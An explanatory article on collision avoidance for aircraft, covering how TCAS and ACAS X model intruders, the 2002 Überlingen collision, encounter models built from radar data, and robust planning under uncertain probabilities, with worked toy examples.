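# Adversarial and unpredictable intruders in autonomous collision avoidance: how they are modelled and why robustness is tested separately

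## The collision avoidance problem and the kinds of intruder

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft, works out whether one is about to come dangerously close, and recommends or flies a manoeuvre to prevent it. Large airliners have carried such systems since the 1990s. Engineers are now adapting them to drones and helicopters, and satellite operators face a related problem in orbit. The system controls only one of the two craft, so its designers must assume something about how the other will move, and a manoeuvre that is safe under one assumption can be fatal under another.

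*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate of mid-air collisions for jet transports at about one in 650 million flight hours, almost a hundred times lower than in 1970, although traffic has grown eightfold. For private and other non-airline flying in the United States, the rate is about one in four million hours. With so few accidents to learn from, designers depend heavily on simulation, which requires an assumption about the other aircraft.

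### The final minute

Airspace design and flight planning are the first layer of keeping aircraft apart. For example, eastbound flights take odd altitudes and westbound flights even ones. In the next layer, air traffic controllers instruct crews to climb, descend or turn, and in less structured airspace pilots watch for other aircraft. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) uses the term separation assurance for the task of keeping a minimum safe distance in all phases of flight. Collision avoidance is the last layer and acts mostly in the final minute before a possible collision, when planning and control have already failed.

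The *ownship* is the aircraft that the system controls or advises. The *intruder* is the aircraft that the ownship has to avoid, and the term does not imply hostility.

The system must detect the intruder, predict whether the two paths lead to a collision, and choose a manoeuvre. Detection usually relies on the intruder's transponder, a radio that answers interrogations with an identity and an altitude; the delay of the reply gives the range. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the alert thresholds of TCAS, the warning system on today's airliners. Above 20,000 feet, the crew hears a first alert 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach and an instruction to climb or descend at 35 seconds. The designers counted on the crew to reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds of that instruction. Earlier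 instructions would leave more time to manoeuvre, but many would be unnecessary, and pilots lose trust in a system that raises too many false alarms.

Engineers usually count *near mid-air collisions* (NMACs), in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, rather than actual collisions. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten is an actual collision. The definition also makes simulation simpler, because each aircraft can be treated as a moving point without modelling its shape.

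### One vertical encounter as a decision problem

An ownship is in level flight, and an intruder 300 feet above it is descending at 600 feet per minute. In 30 seconds the two will be over the same spot on the ground. If neither aircraft changes its path, the intruder will have descended 300 feet by then and they will collide. The ownship can climb, descend or stay level.

Such a problem is usually expressed as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions with random outcomes in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the present situation, called the *state*, and the action taken. For vertical manoeuvres, Katz and colleagues describe the state with five quantities: the relative altitude, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the advisory already in force, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. This time stands in for the whole horizontal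 geometry, which a climb or descent cannot change.

The *transition probability* T(s, a, s′) is the chance that state s becomes state s′ at the next step if the ownship takes action a. These probabilities include the assumption about how the intruder behaves. ACAS X, the designated successor to TCAS, models the intruder's accelerations as random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, and the pilot's response delay as random too. The *reward* R(s, a) scores each step, with a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A *policy* is a rule that chooses a manoeuvre based on the information available to the ownship. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually the sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ) over all time steps t, where the discount γ is below one so that later rewards count less.

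An MDP assumes that the ownship knows the state, but real sensors leave it uncertain. Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, therefore used the MDP only for sensors that locate the intruder precisely. Their model of the TCAS sensor reports altitude in steps of 25 feet and has a bearing error with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. At a range of five nautical miles, a 10-degree error shifts the intruder's estimated position sideways by nearly a nautical mile.

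For imprecise sensors they used a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, in which the true state is only partly observed. It adds a probability O(s′, a, o) of receiving observation o when action a has led to state s′. The ownship carries a belief b, which gives a probability to every possible state, and updates it after each reading by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

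The sum carries the old belief forward through the transition model, and the factor in front gives more weight to states that make the new reading more likely. Suppose the belief gives equal probability to the intruder being above or below, and the sensor is right four times in five. One reading of "above" raises the probability that the intruder is above to 0.8. A second, independent one raises it to about 0.94, provided the intruder has not crossed between readings. The policy then maps beliefs, instead of states, to manoeuvres. Because the update uses T, a wrong assumption about the intruder distorts the estimate of where it is now as well as the forecast of where it will go.

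### Five kinds of intruder

The adjectives used for intruders are easy to confuse because some describe the aircraft's equipment, some describe how it flies, and one describes its pilot's intent.

Cooperative and non-cooperative intruders differ in their equipment. A *cooperative* intruder shares its position and coordinates its manoeuvres. The standard example is two airliners with TCAS. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses its manoeuvre first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb", which obliges the other to pick a compatible manoeuvre. A *non-cooperative* intruder does neither, whatever its intentions. Katz and colleagues mention gliders and ultralights, which may have no transponder, so the ownship has to find them by radar or camera. The camera modelled by Temizer and colleagues measures angles but not range.

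Two more terms describe behaviour. A *non-compliant* intruder has received an instruction to manoeuvre and does something else, as the Tupolev did over Überlingen in 2002. An *erratic* intruder departs from the expected pattern without aiming at a collision. One example is a light aircraft whose pilot is practising aerobatics and has not noticed the traffic. That aircraft may well carry a working transponder, so the ownship can locate it exactly but can barely predict where it will be in 20 seconds.

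An *adversarial* intruder intentionally tries to make avoidance fail, as when an operator steers an interceptor drone to ram another aircraft. The term also applies when the intent exists only in the designer's model. A designer may plan as if a harmless glider were trying to hit the ownship, because a policy that avoids a collision under that assumption will also avoid one whatever the glider does by accident, within the same limits of speed and acceleration.

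The categories overlap because some describe an intruder's equipment and others its behaviour or intent. A ramming drone is probably non-cooperative too, but the lack of a transponder is almost no evidence that an aircraft's pilot is hostile.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with a crew of two were both at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance, on tracks that crossed at right angles. Both carried TCAS. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German air accident investigation bureau (BFU), shows that little remained of the outer layers of protection. One controller in Zurich was working two radar screens and dealing with a late arrival at another airport while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres.

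The controller saw the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds after he began speaking, as the Tupolev's crew pushed the nose down, TCAS issued its own instructions: "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb, but the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction, and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too. Fourteen seconds after its first instruction, TCAS instructed them to descend faster, and obeying it reduced the height difference between the two aircraft. The jets collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

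The TCAS instruction to the Boeing was sound, assuming the Tupolev would climb. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the first pair of TCAS instructions would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The BFU also concluded that the controller's late instruction would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted.

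TCAS could reverse its original instruction if an intruder moved the wrong way, but only under conditions meant to prevent frequent reversals, which would undermine the system's credibility. One condition was that the aircraft already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The BFU found that the conditions were never met while both aircraft were descending. According to Eurocontrol's analysis, a modification that existed before the accident would have produced a reversal, and enough separation if the Boeing's crew had followed it.

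Nobody on the Tupolev was reckless or hostile. Its flight manual described obedience to air traffic control as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional instrument, and according to the FAA account, investigators concluded that both crews followed the procedures they had learned. An intruder model that uses random accelerations centred on zero will rate this sequence of events as far less likely than it is, because such accelerations tend to cancel out over half a minute, while a crew following an instruction that contradicts TCAS keeps accelerating in the same direction.

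### How orbit differs

Katz and colleagues list spacecraft among the fields that could learn from aviation, and note that NASA is beginning to assess best practices for collision avoidance in orbit. The decision has the same form as in aviation, but almost every quantity in it is different. A satellite operator usually learns of a close approach hours or days ahead, which leaves time to wait for better tracking data. A manoeuvre uses propellant that the operator cannot normally replace, so each unnecessary one shortens the satellite's working life, whereas an unnecessary manoeuvre by an airliner causes a small delay and annoys the crew.

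The uncertainty also differs between air and orbit. In the air, the intruder's position is often known fairly well, but its pilot's next move is much less certain. In orbit, many of the neighbouring objects are debris or dead satellites that cannot manoeuvre, and their motion follows from gravity and drag. The uncertainty there is mostly about position, because small tracking errors grow as the forecast runs forward, until the region in which an object might be is far larger than the object. Few objects can change course at will, but one that does so unannounced invalidates the forecast on which the long warning time depends, and the problem is worse if that object may be hostile.

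### Nominal and worst-case performance

The vertical encounter described earlier shows why the choice of intruder model matters so much. In this example, the ownship commits to one action and starts it five seconds later, and any climb or descent is at 1,500 feet per minute. The intruder immediately does one of three things, with made-up probabilities that stand in for a traffic statistic. The score for each outcome is the vertical distance between the two aircraft at their closest approach.

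| Intruder's behaviour | Probability | Ownship climbs | Ownship descends | Ownship stays level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off | 80% | 325 ft | 925 ft | 300 ft |
| Keeps descending at 600 ft/min | 15% | 625 ft | 625 ft | 0 ft |
| Steepens to 1,800 ft/min | 5% | 1,225 ft | 25 ft | 600 ft |
| Average | | 415 ft | 835 ft | 270 ft |
| Lowest | | 325 ft | 25 ft | 0 ft |

*Nominal performance* is how well a policy does when the world matches the single expected model, measured here by the average. By that measure, descending is twice as good as climbing. *Worst-case performance* is a policy's lowest value over the *uncertainty set*, which contains all the intruder behaviours or probabilities the policy must handle. If the set consists of the three behaviours in the table, only descending, of the two, can end in an NMAC.

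Real systems put a large penalty on collisions, and with such a penalty the average would also favour climbing, as long as the model gives the steep descent some probability. If the traffic data contain no such descent and the model gives it zero probability, the penalty is multiplied by zero, however large it is, and the policy goes back to descending.

Planning for the worst case also depends on which intruder behaviours the designer thought to include. If the designer adds a fourth behaviour, in which the intruder reverses into a climb of 650 feet per minute, the intruder meets a climbing ownship at exactly the same height. Each of the ownship's three actions then has a worst case inside the NMAC limits, so it cannot safely commit to any of them and has to keep observing the intruder and be ready to change its manoeuvre.

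## Planning against an intruder drawn from traffic data

TCAS and ACAS X both treat the intruder as ordinary traffic, whose pilot gives the ownship no particular attention and flies roughly as other pilots have flown. TCAS considers only the intruder's most likely path, an approach that Kochenderfer (2011) calls nominal propagation, while ACAS X weighs all the paths in its model by their probability. Worst-case methods instead search the intruder's possible manoeuvres for any that ends in an NMAC. Kochenderfer objects that these methods alert too often, which makes pilots less willing to comply and can push the ownship towards a third aircraft.

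### TCAS and the straight line

TCAS extends each aircraft's current path in a straight line. It divides the range to the intruder by the closure rate to get the time to closest approach, called *tau*. For example, an intruder six nautical miles away and closing at 600 knots has a tau of 36 seconds. A similar calculation gives the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. TCAS declares the intruder a threat only if it is close enough, in distance or in time, to meet both a range test and an altitude test.

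The range test makes one allowance for an intruder that does not fly straight. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, a 2010 report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory by Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, describes a shorter time called modified tau, which is roughly the time until the intruder enters a protective sphere around the ownship. This leaves a margin in case the intruder accelerates towards the ownship. Modified tau also catches slow approaches. An aircraft half a mile away and closing at 20 knots is already dangerously near, but its tau is 90 seconds.

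Once TCAS has identified a threat, it simulates a climb and a descent. In both simulations, the ownship's pilot does nothing for five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of g until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute, while the intruder holds its vertical rate. TCAS chooses the direction that avoids crossing the intruder's altitude if that gives enough separation, and otherwise the direction that gives more separation. It then selects the weakest instruction that gives the required separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the required separation is 400 feet and the four candidates range from limiting the present climb to descending at 2,500 feet per minute. TCAS selects a descent at 1,500 feet per minute, the gentlest candidate that achieves 400 feet.

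TCAS repeats the calculation every second, so it can strengthen or reverse its instruction if the intruder departs from the predicted line. But each new forecast is still a single line. Engineers compensated by enlarging the protected zone and adding special rules. This led to more unnecessary alerts and meant that changing one rule could have unexpected effects elsewhere in the logic.

The assumed five-second pilot response is also an idealisation. Kochenderfer and colleagues cite a study by Kuchar and Drumm of TCAS records from the Boston area, in which only 13% of pilot responses were as prompt and as strong as TCAS assumes. In 63% of cases the pilot moved the right way but too slowly or too gently. In the other 24% the pilot moved the opposite way, in some cases probably because the pilot could see the other aircraft and thought the instruction unnecessary.

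### The intruder as a random draw

ACAS X replaces the line with a spread of possible paths. The 2010 report demonstrates this with a simplified head-on encounter that starts 20 seconds before closest approach. The intruder's vertical acceleration is random noise drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 foot per second squared. The ownship's acceleration follows the same distribution until its pilot responds to an advisory.

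With one independent draw per second, the standard deviation after 20 seconds is about 270 feet per minute for the intruder's vertical rate and only about 50 feet for its altitude, measured from the straight-line forecast. The spread is narrow because independent draws tend to cancel out. A pilot who held a steady acceleration of 1 foot per second squared in one direction would end up 200 feet from the forecast. Each second of that flight is ordinary under the model, but only about one in 19,000 simulated paths would end at least that far off in that direction.

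The pilot's delay is random as well. After an advisory, the pilot has a fixed probability p of beginning to respond in each second, which gives a geometric distribution. With p at 0.25 and one second for the advisory to take effect, the average delay is five seconds, as in TCAS, but about 7% of pilots take more than ten. This covers the slow crews in the Boston records, but not the ones who went the wrong way. The reason for the added complexity, given by Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, is that logic optimised for a pilot who always responds identically can be less safe when real pilots deviate.

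The designer also has to assign a penalty to each outcome. In the simplified problem, a conflict has a penalty of 1 and an alert has a penalty of λ, which the 2010 report sets at an admittedly arbitrary 0.1. With these values, an alert is worth issuing only if it lowers the probability of a conflict by more than ten percentage points. For the full ACAS X, designers tuned a longer list of penalties over many rounds of simulation.

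The state must have few variables, or the grid becomes too large. Fully describing two aircraft in three dimensions takes 11 variables, and a grid with 21 values for each would have 3.5 × 10¹⁴ points. The vertical logic uses only the five quantities introduced earlier, which reduces the grid to 2.14 million points in the simplified problem. Replacing the horizontal geometry with a single time assumes that the intruder's horizontal motion does not depend on any vertical motion, including the ownship's climb or descent.

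### One step backwards

*Dynamic programming* finds the best action for every state by starting at closest approach, where the outcome is known, and working back a second at a time. If J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s onwards, then

J(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) J(s′) ]

where c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and the sum is the average cost of the states that may follow, weighted by their probabilities.

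A toy example with made-up probabilities shows how this planning works. Heights are measured in steps of 100 feet, and a conflict means that the aircraft are level at closest approach. If the ownship does nothing, the intruder's relative height over the next second stays the same with probability 0.5, rises one step with probability 0.25, or falls one step with probability 0.25. A climb or descent takes effect at once and moves the ownship one step, in addition to the same random shift. The penalty is 0.1 for each second of advisory and 1 for a conflict.

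If the intruder is 100 feet above the ownship with one second left, doing nothing leads to a conflict only if the relative height shrinks by a step, so the expected penalty is 0.25. If the ownship descends, the intruder cannot end up level with it, and the only penalty is 0.1 for the advisory. Descending is therefore best, and the value of that state is 0.1. If the aircraft are level, doing nothing has an expected penalty of 0.5, while climbing or descending has one of 0.35, made up of 0.1 for the advisory and 0.25 for the chance of conflict. If the intruder is 200 feet above, doing nothing cannot lead to a conflict and has no penalty.

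These three values are all that the calculation needs to go back another second. For the level state with two seconds left, doing nothing leads to the level state again with probability 0.5 and to a 100-foot gap with probability 0.5:

0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.225

Descending leads to the level state with probability 0.25, to a 100-foot gap with probability 0.5 and to a 200-foot gap with probability 0.25:

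0.10 + 0.25 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.2375

| Time left | Intruder's position | No advisory | Climb | Descend | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 100 ft above | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Descend |
| 1 s | Level | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Either manoeuvre |
| 2 s | 100 ft above | 0.1375 | 0.325 | 0.125 | Descend |
| 2 s | Level | 0.225 | 0.2375 | 0.2375 | Wait |

The same procedure handles as many as ten million states on the real problem. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) report in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that the computation takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produces a table of about 300 megabytes. Such a model has an enormous number of possible paths, but the backward calculation never lists them, because each state's value summarises everything that can follow from it.

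### Waiting and staying silent

In the last row of the table, with two seconds left, the best action is to do nothing if the intruder is at the same altitude, but to descend if it is 100 feet higher. ACAS X behaves in the same way. When both aircraft are in level flight at nearly the same altitude, its optimised policy delays the alert, which surprised many engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. There is no reason yet to prefer climbing or descending, and within a second or two the aircraft may drift apart, making the right direction clear or an advisory unnecessary.

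How long to wait depends on the penalties in the model. In the toy example, an ownship with no penalty for alerting would manoeuvre immediately, because two seconds of avoidance are safer than one. A real system also has to consider that an early advisory in the wrong direction may need to be reversed later, which loses time and reduces the crew's confidence.

The policy also issues no advisory when a manoeuvre cannot help. In the simplified problem the pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, so an advisory issued four seconds before closest approach changes nothing. If the pilot in the toy model could not respond in the final second, an advisory to a level ownship would have a cost of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for no advisory. Staying silent is correct if the pilot model is accurate, though to a passenger it would look as if the system had given up at the worst moment. The actual ACAS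 X model gives some probability to faster responses, so a late advisory has some chance of working and the region without advisories shrinks.

### Looking up the answer in flight

The ownship carries the finished table and consults it once a second. Real altitudes and speeds fall between the grid points, so the system interpolates. It also has to allow for sensor error, and does so by averaging the cost of each action over its belief:

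best action = arg minₐ Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the stored cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In the toy example, suppose two seconds are left and it is uncertain whether the intruder is 100 feet above or 100 feet below. If the belief that it is above is 0.8, as it was after one reading in the earlier sensor example, the expected cost is 0.165 for descending and 0.1375 for waiting, so the ownship waits. At 0.94, the belief after a second reading, the expected cost of descending falls to 0.137, making it slightly better than waiting.

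This method, known as QMDP, is an approximation that scores each action as if all uncertainty about the present state will be gone by the next second, so it never recommends a manoeuvre just to get a better view. The 2010 report accepts this for transponder-based and satellite-based tracking, where the ownship's manoeuvres hardly affect how well it can locate the intruder. Manoeuvres affect tracking more when the sensor is a camera or a forward-looking radar. Temizer and colleagues' POMDP policies for such sensors kept the collision risk low by having the ownship manoeuvre somewhat more.

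### How engineers build an encounter model

Engineers need far more realistic encounters between two aircraft to test such a policy than flight trials could supply, so they generate them with an *encounter model*. The first encounter models, made to test TCAS in the 1980s, came mainly from radar data. For the later generation, Lincoln Laboratory used nine months of tracks from more than 120 radars across the United States.

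The engineers first search the raw tracks for encounters and extract the quantities that describe each one, such as altitude, speed, vertical rate and turn rate. They then fit a joint probability distribution to these quantities, because they depend on one another. For example, aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, and a model that drew altitude and speed separately would generate aircraft flying at airliner altitudes at the speed of a light aircraft.

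Researchers usually model encounters with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram whose links show which quantities influence which, with a probability table for each quantity. One network describes the start of the encounter. A second, called a dynamic Bayesian network, describes how the quantities at one moment influence those at the next. To produce an encounter, the computer draws a starting geometry from the first network, then uses the second to generate each later moment in turn. Software can learn both the links and the tables from the radar data.

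Katz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model by whether the two aircraft share a controller. *Correlated* models cover aircraft that have transponders and are in contact with air traffic control. A controller who turns one aircraft often has the other in mind, so the model samples both paths jointly. *Uncorrelated* models cover pilots who fly by sight with nobody coordinating them, so the model samples the two paths independently and combines them into an encounter.

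Engineers have built uncorrelated models for many kinds of aircraft, including helicopter air ambulances, small drones, gliders, balloons and airships. Not all of these leave good radar tracks, so some work on small drones starts from maps of infrastructure, on the assumption that a drone inspecting a power line will fly along it. For aircraft with too few flights to yield statistics, such as planned city air taxis, modellers rely on expert judgement. The resulting model reflects how they expect these aircraft to fly, and simulating more encounters will not correct a mistaken expectation.

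Some planners need to know only where traffic is dense. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (2026) uses recorded position broadcasts to map traffic density around Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, so that an aircraft in an emergency can choose a path away from the busy arrival and departure routes. Such a map gives the probability of finding an aircraft in a given place but does not describe how that aircraft would move in an encounter.

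### The planner's intruder and the tester's intruder

The planner and the tests therefore use different models of the intruder. The planner's model is a point with a vertical rate and random accelerations. In the tests, the intruder's motion comes from the radar-based networks, and it flies in three dimensions, with turns, changes of speed and limits on pitch and bank. Kochenderfer and colleagues optimised their 2010 logic on the planner's model and tested it on 500,000 encounters with intruders from the networks.

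The planner's model is cruder mainly because each variable added to the state multiplies the size of the table. The 2010 report does not establish how much a richer model would improve the policy, and suggests keeping the simple one if the improvement is small.

In one simulated encounter, the intruder had been climbing at about 1,800 feet per minute for 21 seconds when the logic told the ownship to descend and pass below it. Six seconds later the intruder began to level off, and the ownship descended into an NMAC. Levelling off after a climb is common in a model built on radar tracks but extremely unlikely in the planner's model. If the intruder levels off over ten seconds, its vertical rate changes by more than nine standard deviations under the planner's random accelerations.

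TCAS resolved the same encounter by strengthening its instruction, whereas the 2010 logic could not change an advisory once issued. Later versions can, which largely explains why such a simple intruder model works in ordinary traffic. The intruder's vertical rate is part of the state, so as soon as the tracker registers a change, the table supplies costs for the new situation. The ownship then loses a few seconds to an unexpected manoeuvre, which is usually acceptable if the intruder flies steadily afterwards.

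The gap can also produce needless alerts. An early ACAS X prototype issued 38% more advisories than TCAS on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. Kochenderfer and colleagues (2012) attribute this to the planner's model, which did not explicitly represent such approaches.

### The pilot missing from both models

Neither model contains a pilot who watches the ownship and steers to close the distance. A pursuer's acceleration would depend on whether the ownship is above or below and whether it is climbing or descending, but in the planner's model the intruder's next acceleration has the same distribution in all these cases. The random noise is also very unlikely to produce a pursuit by chance. TCAS assumes that an airline crew obeying an advisory accelerates at a quarter of g, or about 8 feet per second squared. In the 2010 model, that is an eight-standard-deviation draw, with a probability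 below one in a thousand trillion, and a pursuer would need about three in a row to match the ownship's new vertical rate. The computation may leave out such draws, because it replaces the bell curve with a small number of sample accelerations.

The intruder used in testing is much more varied, but it does not react to the ownship either. In the 2010 report's simulations, the encounter model scripts both aircraft's manoeuvres before the encounter begins. When the ownship receives an advisory, it departs from its script, while the intruder continues to follow its own. Correlated models do not change this, because they match the intruder's path to the one the ownship would have flown without the advisory. In some simulations the intruder also has a collision avoidance system and does react, but by moving away.

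More radar data would not fill the gap. Hostile interceptions are rare in civil traffic, and even a recorded pursuer would not react to the ownship in simulation, because the recording contains the path the pursuer flew but not the rule it used to choose that path. If the ownship climbs where the original target descended, the recorded pursuer still dives. The same limit applies to the more than 100,000 real encounters that the ACAS X team replayed against its new logic.

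In the toy problem, waiting was best for a level ownship with two seconds left because the aircraft had an even chance of drifting apart in the next second. A pursuer that corrects every drift removes that chance, so the ownship reaches the last second still level, where the table gives an expected cost of 0.35 instead of the 0.225 that justified waiting. Even 0.35 is too low, because it is based on a descent working three times out of four, and a descent never works against a pursuer that can match it.

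## Planning against a range of intruder probabilities

The toy problem in the last section assumed the intruder had a 25% chance of rising one step each second, and the 2010 logic assumed its pilot had a 25% chance per second of beginning to respond. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but the best manoeuvre can depend on them. An *uncertain POMDP* replaces them with ranges, and the planner looks for a policy that meets its target for all probabilities within those ranges.

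### Ignorance of the odds

Suppose the intruder levelled off in 20 of 100 recorded encounters. The best estimate of the probability is 20%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 29%. With the same proportion in 10,000 encounters, the interval narrows to between 19.2% and 20.8%. The next intruder is still no easier to predict, because about one in five will level off. More data reduce uncertainty about the probability, which researchers call *epistemic* uncertainty, but do not reduce the randomness in what each intruder does, which they call *aleatoric* uncertainty.

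An ordinary POMDP gives each uncertain outcome a single fixed probability. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs*, give the example of a system that advises human operators. Some operators are more likely to respond than others, so an interval of probabilities can describe them all where a single value cannot.

An uncertain POMDP has the same states, actions, observations and rewards as an ordinary one, but each transition probability T(s, a, s′) is an interval instead of a single number. Choosing one number from every interval gives an ordinary POMDP, provided the next-state probabilities for each state and action add up to one. The uncertainty set is the infinite set of all POMDPs that can be produced this way. Sensor accuracies can be intervals too, because a standard transformation turns uncertain observations into uncertain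 transitions by adding states.

The designer also sets a target, such as a 95% probability of finishing the encounter without a collision. A policy that meets the target in every POMDP in the collection *robustly satisfies* it. This guarantee holds only if the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. If a designer estimates 20 probabilities from independent data and takes a 95% confidence interval for each, the chance that all 20 intervals contain their true values is only about 36%.

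### The worst odds for one step

If the ownship knows the state, the planner can still work backwards from the end of the encounter, as in the last section. The only change is that each step now uses the least favourable probabilities that the intervals allow:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + min_T Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

This is the *robust Bellman equation*. V(s) is the best worst-case value from state s onwards, and the minimum is taken over all distributions that fit the intervals for s and a. Researchers treat the calculation as a game in which the ownship picks the action and an imaginary opponent, called *nature*, picks the probabilities. The equation relies on *rectangularity*, which means that nature's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choice for any other. Without rectangularity, the worst-case probabilities for two states might be incompatible, and minimising at each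 state separately could give too low a value.

The inner minimisation is easy to do by hand. The example below uses made-up numbers, and the value of a state is the probability of avoiding an NMAC for the rest of the encounter.

| Intruder's next move | Value of the next state | Interval | Nominal probability | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off | 1 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
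| Keeps descending | 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Steepens its descent | 0 | 0.05 to 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Expected value | | | 0.86 | 0.66 |

Every move first gets its lowest probability. These add up to 0.65, which leaves 0.35. The steeper descent has the lowest value, so it gets another 0.25, the most its upper bound allows. The remaining 0.10 goes to the next-worst move, raising its probability from 0.1 to 0.2. The worst-case value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.66.

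The probabilities have to be chosen together, because they must sum to 1. Taking the most pessimistic end of each interval separately would give probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, and a value of 0.58, but those probabilities sum to only 0.9, so no intruder could have them.

Now suppose the ownship has a second action worth 0.8 whatever the intruder does. A planner using the nominal probabilities chooses the first action, which it values at 0.86, while a robust planner chooses the second.

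The same can happen in the toy problem from the last section, where a level ownship with two seconds left did best to wait. Let the probability that the relative height stays the same lie between 0.4 and 0.6 instead of being exactly 0.5, and let the probabilities of a rise and of a fall each lie between 0.15 and 0.35. That problem counts costs, so the ownship minimises and nature maximises. With one second left, the worst-case cost is 0.45 if the aircraft are level, 0.10 if they are 100 feet apart and zero if they are 200 feet apart. With two seconds left and the aircraft level, the costs are:

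Waiting: 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.31

Descending: 0.10 + 0.35 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.3075

With fixed probabilities, waiting is slightly better, at 0.225 against 0.2375 for manoeuvring at once. With the intervals, manoeuvring at once is slightly better, because the benefit of waiting depends on the aircraft drifting apart, and the worst-case probabilities make that less likely. Those probabilities also depend on the manoeuvre. The worst case is a higher chance that the intruder descends if the ownship descends, and a higher chance that it climbs if the ownship climbs.

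When the ownship can observe the state, computers solve such problems efficiently. *Robust value iteration* repeats the calculation above until the values settle, and *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) notes that two widely used tools, PRISM and Storm, include it. A policy that is optimal in the worst case can still be a poor choice in milder conditions. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares two actions, one with a fixed probability p of slipping and one with an interval whose worst end is p. Their worst-case values are equal, so PRISM returns one of them arbitrarily, but the second is better whenever its actual slip probability is below p. Running the calculation again with the most favourable odds, only on the policies that tied for the best worst case, solves this problem.

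### Controllers with memory

The problem becomes much harder when the ownship cannot observe the state. The belief update in the first section needs exact probabilities, and with intervals it produces a range of beliefs instead of a single one. Suppose a sensor is right between 70% and 90% of the time and the intruder is initially equally likely to be above or below. After one reading of "above", the probability that the intruder is above is between 0.7 and 0.9. After a second reading of "above", it is between about 0.84 and 0.99.

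Planners can extend dynamic programming to handle a range of probabilities, but only for small models. Even with exact probabilities, no algorithm can find the best policy for every POMDP whose goal is to finish at the lowest expected cost. The problem is still NP-hard for policies without memory, so no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time.

Cubuktepe and colleagues therefore search among *finite-state controllers*, which replace the belief with a small, fixed number of memory states. Such a controller has two rules. One selects an action, possibly at random, based on the current memory state and the latest observation, and the other selects the next memory state.

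A controller for the vertical encounter could have three memory states: "no reading yet", "last reading above" and "last reading below". It stays level after the first reading, descends if two readings in a row put the intruder above, climbs if two in a row put it below, and otherwise keeps waiting. It needs no probabilities in flight, but its memory state is the same after two agreeing readings as after ten.

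To compute a controller, Cubuktepe and colleagues first combine the aircraft model with the memory. Each pair of an aircraft model state and a memory state becomes one state of a larger model, so the policy needs no memory of its own there. With five memory states, the larger model is up to five times the size of the aircraft model.

### From infinitely many constraints to a finite list

The search then becomes an optimisation problem whose unknowns are the probability of each action in each state and the value rₛ that the policy guarantees from each state. States that produce the same observation must have the same action probabilities, since the ownship cannot tell them apart. The solver maximises the value of the initial state.

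Cubuktepe and colleagues rewrite the model so that the ownship's choices and the uncertain outcomes occur in separate states. In a state with uncertain outcomes, the constraint is

rₛ ≤ R(s) + Σₛ′ P(s, s′) rₛ′ for every P that the intervals allow

An interval contains infinitely many numbers, so this line stands for infinitely many constraints, and no solver can check them one at a time. *Dualisation* replaces them with a finite number. The table above shows how this works. Choose any reference value λ. Give every move worth more than λ its lowest probability and every move worth less its highest, ignoring whether the probabilities add up to one, and compute

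floor(λ) = λ + Σ lower bound × (value − λ) − Σ upper bound × (λ − value)

where the first sum covers the moves worth more than λ and the second those worth less. The result can never exceed the true worst case. For any real distribution the expected value equals λ plus the average difference from λ, and the formula makes each part of that difference as small as its interval permits.

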